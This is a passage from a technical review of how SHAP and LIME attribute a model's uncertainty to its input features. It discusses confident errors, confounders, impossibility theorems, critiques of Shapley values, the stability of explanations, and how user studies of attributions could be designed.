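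Wang and colleagues did not compare their explanations with SHAP applied to an uncertainty score, or test any decisions about which measurement to take next. Their method is much faster. It computes the uncertainty score in 0.002 seconds per case, whereas KernelSHAP needs many model runs for each explanation. A direct comparison could use past patients with complete records. Researchers would hide several test results, use egRUE, SHAP and the expected fall in entropy separately to choose one to reveal, and measure which method led to the fewest wrong diagnoses for the same cost.

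## What the explanations cannot show about reliability

An uncertainty attribution divides a model's uncertainty estimate among its input features. Even an exact division can mislead people, either because the estimate is a poor guide to the model's errors or because they infer more from the attribution than it supports.

### Confident errors

A low uncertainty score doesn't mean that a prediction is right, and an attribution can make a wrong prediction look safer. Suppose a logistic regression has one feature, $x$, and a logit of $2x$. Its training examples are evenly spaced from $x = -2$ to $x = 2$, and its predictions on them have an average entropy of 0.384 nats. With these examples as the baseline, the Shapley value of $x$ is a prediction's entropy minus 0.384 nats.

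| $x$ | Entropy (nats) | Shapley value of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | +0.309 |
| 1 | 0.365 | −0.019 |
| 2 | 0.090 | −0.294 |
| 10 | 0.00000004 | −0.384 |

By this measure, $x$ removes more uncertainty at 10 than at any value in the training data, even though the model has no information about inputs above 2. The true relationship could level off or reverse there. LIME with a narrow kernel would also miss the problem, giving $x$ a weight close to zero because the entropy is almost flat around $x = 10$. A calibration check wouldn't catch it either if the held-out data covered the same range as the training data.

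The value of −0.384 is still correct, because the entropy at $x = 10$ is that far below its average. The problem is the score, so the obvious remedy is to explain a different one.

An ensemble helps only if its members extrapolate differently. Suppose three logistic regressions have logits of $1.5x$, $2x$ and $2.5x$. The epistemic part of their entropy is 0.009 nats at $x = 1$ and about 0.0000001 at $x = 10$. The members agree more as $x$ moves away from the data, because each extends a straight line in the same direction. Flexible neural networks might do better, although nothing in the training data forces them to differ at $x = 10$. If two of them gave "positive" a probability of 0.99 there and the third gave it 0.10, the epistemic part would be 0.47 nats.

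Zhu and colleagues list distance-based methods among the main ways to estimate uncertainty. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example, which is 8 at $x = 10$ and close to zero between −2 and 2. An attribution of this score would correctly identify $x$ as the reason the input is unusual. However, the score measures only how unfamiliar an input is. If the logit of $2x$ still holds at $x = 10$, the prediction is right and the high score is a false alarm. Distance also misses errors on familiar inputs. If a faulty instrument reversed the labels of all training examples near $x = 1$, a flexible model would learn the wrong labels, and both its entropy and the distance would be low there. With many features, the distance also depends on how one scales them, and irrelevant features can count as much as important ones.

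### Causes and unrecorded variables

A feature that raises the uncertainty score may not be the reason the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose blood-pressure readings have a variance of 9 when the nurse uses a worn cuff and 1 when the cuff is sound, but nobody records the cuff's condition. Worn cuffs account for 80% of readings in ward A and 20% in ward B, and the two wards take the same number of readings.

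A model whose only input is the ward can at best predict a variance of 7.4 for ward A and 2.6 for ward B. The average is 5, so "ward A" gets an attribution of +2.4. This attribution describes the model accurately, but moving the patients to ward B would not reduce the variance if the cuffs moved with them. LIME and SHAP divide the score among the model's inputs, so the cuff can't appear in the explanation, however many samples they use.

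Recording whether the cuff is worn helps, but the ward may still get part of the attribution. For a worn cuff in ward A, the variance is 4 above average. If SHAP draws missing values independently, the cuff gets all 4. If it draws values that fit the known ones, the cuff gets 2.8 and the ward gets 1.2, because worn cuffs are more common in ward A.

Even the zero for the ward depends on the model having learned to ignore it, which is hard when two features are strongly correlated. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) simulated three features, the first two highly correlated, and an outcome that depended only on the first. It drew 100 subsamples of the data and explained the best-fitting linear model for each. The explanations consistently gave the first feature less importance than it had in the true model. The subsamples all came from the same dataset, so they probably shared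 its chance patterns, which refitting could not remove.

Marx and colleagues distinguish between explaining a model to audit it and explaining the process that generated the data. For the second purpose, they propose reporting a range of explanations. One version of their method collects every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one and reports the range of their attributions. Under certain assumptions, this range contains the attribution for the best possible model with, say, 95% probability. In the hospital, such a range might show that the data can't separate the ward from the cuff. But the range accounts for chance in the data, not for missing variables. If nobody recorded the cuffs, the best possible model would still attribute +2.4 to ward A.

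A feature that stands in for the cause can still be useful. Readings from ward A are less reliable, so the hospital could repeat them without knowing why. To choose a lasting remedy, it would need to know the cause, which it could find by swapping the cuffs between the wards.

### Impossibility theorems

People often take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorems cover any attribution method with two properties:

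- Completeness, which is the efficiency axiom: the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline data.
- Linearity, in a narrow sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

If the class of models is rich enough, a feature's SHAP attribution at an input does not determine how the output behaves as that feature varies near the input. For any such local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both. This is possible because SHAP compares the output with an average that includes distant inputs, and changing the model far from the input moves that average without affecting the behaviour nearby.

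It follows that a model whose output rises with the feature and a model whose output falls can have the same attribution. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to tell the two kinds of model apart. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognizing a falling model, and specificity the worst-case probability of recognizing a rising one. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

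A coin toss reaches this limit, scoring 0.5 on both. The theorem requires baseline data outside the neighbourhood of the input, and models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

Most of this also applies to uncertainty. SHAP is complete and linear for any function it explains, including entropy. But the theorem doesn't apply as stated, because entropy for two labels lies between 0 and 0.693, so no model can have an entropy attribution of +5, and the richness condition has to be changed. The argument still works because it requires only two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution, which are easy to find within these limits.

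They exist even among logistic regressions. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their result because attributions correctly describe how such models behave. The exemption does not cover entropy, which is not a linear function of the features even when the logit is. For example, two models could have logits of $2x - 1$ and $1.07x - 2.07$, where the feature $x$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2.

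| At $x = 1$ | Logit $2x - 1$ | Logit $1.07x - 2.07$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | +1 | −1 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Shapley value of $x$ for entropy | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Effect of a small increase in $x$ on entropy | Falls | Rises |

SHAP applied to the logits would distinguish the two models, giving them attributions of 2 and 1.07. In both models a higher $x$ raises the logit, which moves the first model's prediction away from the decision boundary and the second's towards it. Anyone who wants to know the direction of the effect should therefore look at the prediction as well as the uncertainty attribution.

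Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three of images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether the output would rise and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These tests used explanations of predictions, so they are indirect evidence about uncertainty attributions.

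The theorem does not change the definition of a Shapley value. A value of +0.21 is still a correct measure of how much $x$ contributes relative to the baseline. Someone who wants to know the effect of a small change can make that change and run the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many random trials are needed to detect whether changing a feature can change a model's output. For example, suppose the output changes no faster than the input, and we want to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Then $n$ trials detect such a change with probability at least $1 - 0.6^n$, which is 92% for five trials. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 trials. The formula also works for entropy, which for two labels never changes more than 0.224 times as fast as the logit.

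### Objections to Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features misleadingly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1. It returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$, and $x_3$ otherwise. At the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values guarantee the output 0, so $x_3$ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, but the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0. They also found classifiers in which both failures occur at the same input, so an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one.

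*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with numerical outputs, so it is easy to test whether the objection applies to uncertainty. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. At (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, but the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

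An uncertainty score can't be negative, but we can add 0.5 to every output and multiply the result by 0.3. This gives 0.45, 0 and 0.60, which are all possible entropies for a classifier with two labels. The Shapley values become 0 and 0.075, so the objection fully applies to uncertainty scores too. The conflicting words "great" and "boring" are another example, since both affect the entropy but get a value of zero.

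Whether these values are wrong depends on the question they are used to answer. In the example, the average entropy is 0.375. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected entropy to 0.525 if $x_1$ is unknown and has no effect if $x_1$ is known. The value for $x_2$, 0.075, is the average of these two changes. It is a correct comparison with the baseline, but it does not mean that changing $x_2$ at this input would change the entropy. The critics' definition also has a weakness. It requires a guarantee to hold for every combination of the remaining features, so one impossible combination can be enough to make a feature count as relevant.

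The critics have since concluded that Shapley values are worth keeping. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the failures to SHAP's value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) does too. They propose a value function that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the example, $x_1$ then gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. For a continuous score, the user has to choose a tolerance, such as 0.05 nats, within which two outputs count as the same.

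Under this proposal, uncertainty attributions are never negative, because learning another feature can never break a guarantee, and they always add up to 1. They show which features determine the score, but not whether those features raise or lower it, or by how many nats. The method is best used alongside an ordinary attribution, to check features whose ordinary attributions are close to zero.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two approaches on eleven combinations of dataset and model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the two lists of top features ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison doesn't show which list is more useful to someone trying to understand a model.

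Watson and colleagues discuss both criticisms. They argue that the change in entropy from adding a feature to one particular subset has a clear meaning, because it measures how much the outcome depends on that feature. But they concede that averaging these changes over all subsets makes the result harder to interpret.

### Explanations of uncertain inputs

Explanations tend to be least stable where epistemic uncertainty is high. In March 2026, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reported that SHAP explanations of such inputs shift importance towards columns of random noise. The researchers added up to ten noise columns per original column when training random forests, and up to three when training logistic regressions. They then explained predictions for 50 test inputs with low epistemic uncertainty, 50 with high and 50 chosen at random.

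For the random group, the noise columns' share of the attribution fell between their shares for the other two groups. The paper calls the drift substantial and charts it without giving figures. If the attribution were spread evenly, the original columns would receive only 9% of it, because there are ten noise columns for each original one.

To measure stability, the researchers in the same paper added noise at ten levels to 500 test inputs and compared the SHAP ranking of features before and after. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of features keep their order, and called an explanation stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The table shows their results for a random forest, with the shares for all inputs calculated from the published precision and recall.

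| Dataset | Average $\tau$, all inputs | Average $\tau$, less uncertain half | Stable, all inputs | Stable, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 64% | 74% |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 88% | 100% |

Leaving out the half with higher epistemic uncertainty nearly eliminated unstable explanations for the beans and rice datasets, but helped much less for wine. With a neural network and LIME, the average for wine fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore a useful warning sign of unstable explanations for some models and datasets, but not all.

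The researchers also replaced up to five of the top-ranked features with typical values. Predictions changed more when epistemic uncertainty was low, which they took as evidence that the explanations were more accurate in those cases. The larger changes could also have arisen because the researchers measured the change in log-odds, and a confident prediction has further to move towards the decision boundary than one that starts close to it. Replacing randomly chosen features as well would have helped to separate these two possibilities.

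All these experiments examined explanations of predictions. Uncertainty attributions may be no more stable, since the slope of the entropy changes sign at the decision boundary. This matters because people mostly want uncertainty attributions for uncertain inputs, which lie near that boundary.

Zhu and colleagues recommend withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. That policy doesn't suit epistemic attributions, which are supposed to show how input features contribute to that uncertainty, because it would remove the cases that most need explaining. It seems better to show the attribution together with how much it varies when the input changes slightly, and to withhold it only if it fails the repeatability test.

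Someone who controls a model or the way it is explained can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

### Evidence from users

The user studies described earlier don't show whether LIME or SHAP attributions of uncertainty improve decisions. Chen et al. and Antorán et al. tested how well people could predict a model's behaviour, but someone who predicts it perfectly could still accept a confident prediction that is wrong.

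Wang and colleagues came closer, because they recorded whether medical experts agreed with right and wrong predictions. But they tested their own explanation method, and every expert saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group.

A direct test of whether attributions reduce people's errors would need at least three groups making the same decisions. The first would see the prediction and its uncertainty score, the second would also see the attribution, and the third would see an attribution with its values shuffled among the features. If the second group made fewer errors than the first but no fewer than the third, the benefit would probably come from having an explanation to look at, not from its content.

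Such a trial would have to be much larger than Wang and colleagues' study of five experts. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15% with the usual 80% probability takes about 900 independent decisions per group, and more if each person makes many of them. The cases should include wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, because an attribution that helps people with ambiguous inputs could also make them more willing to accept these errors.
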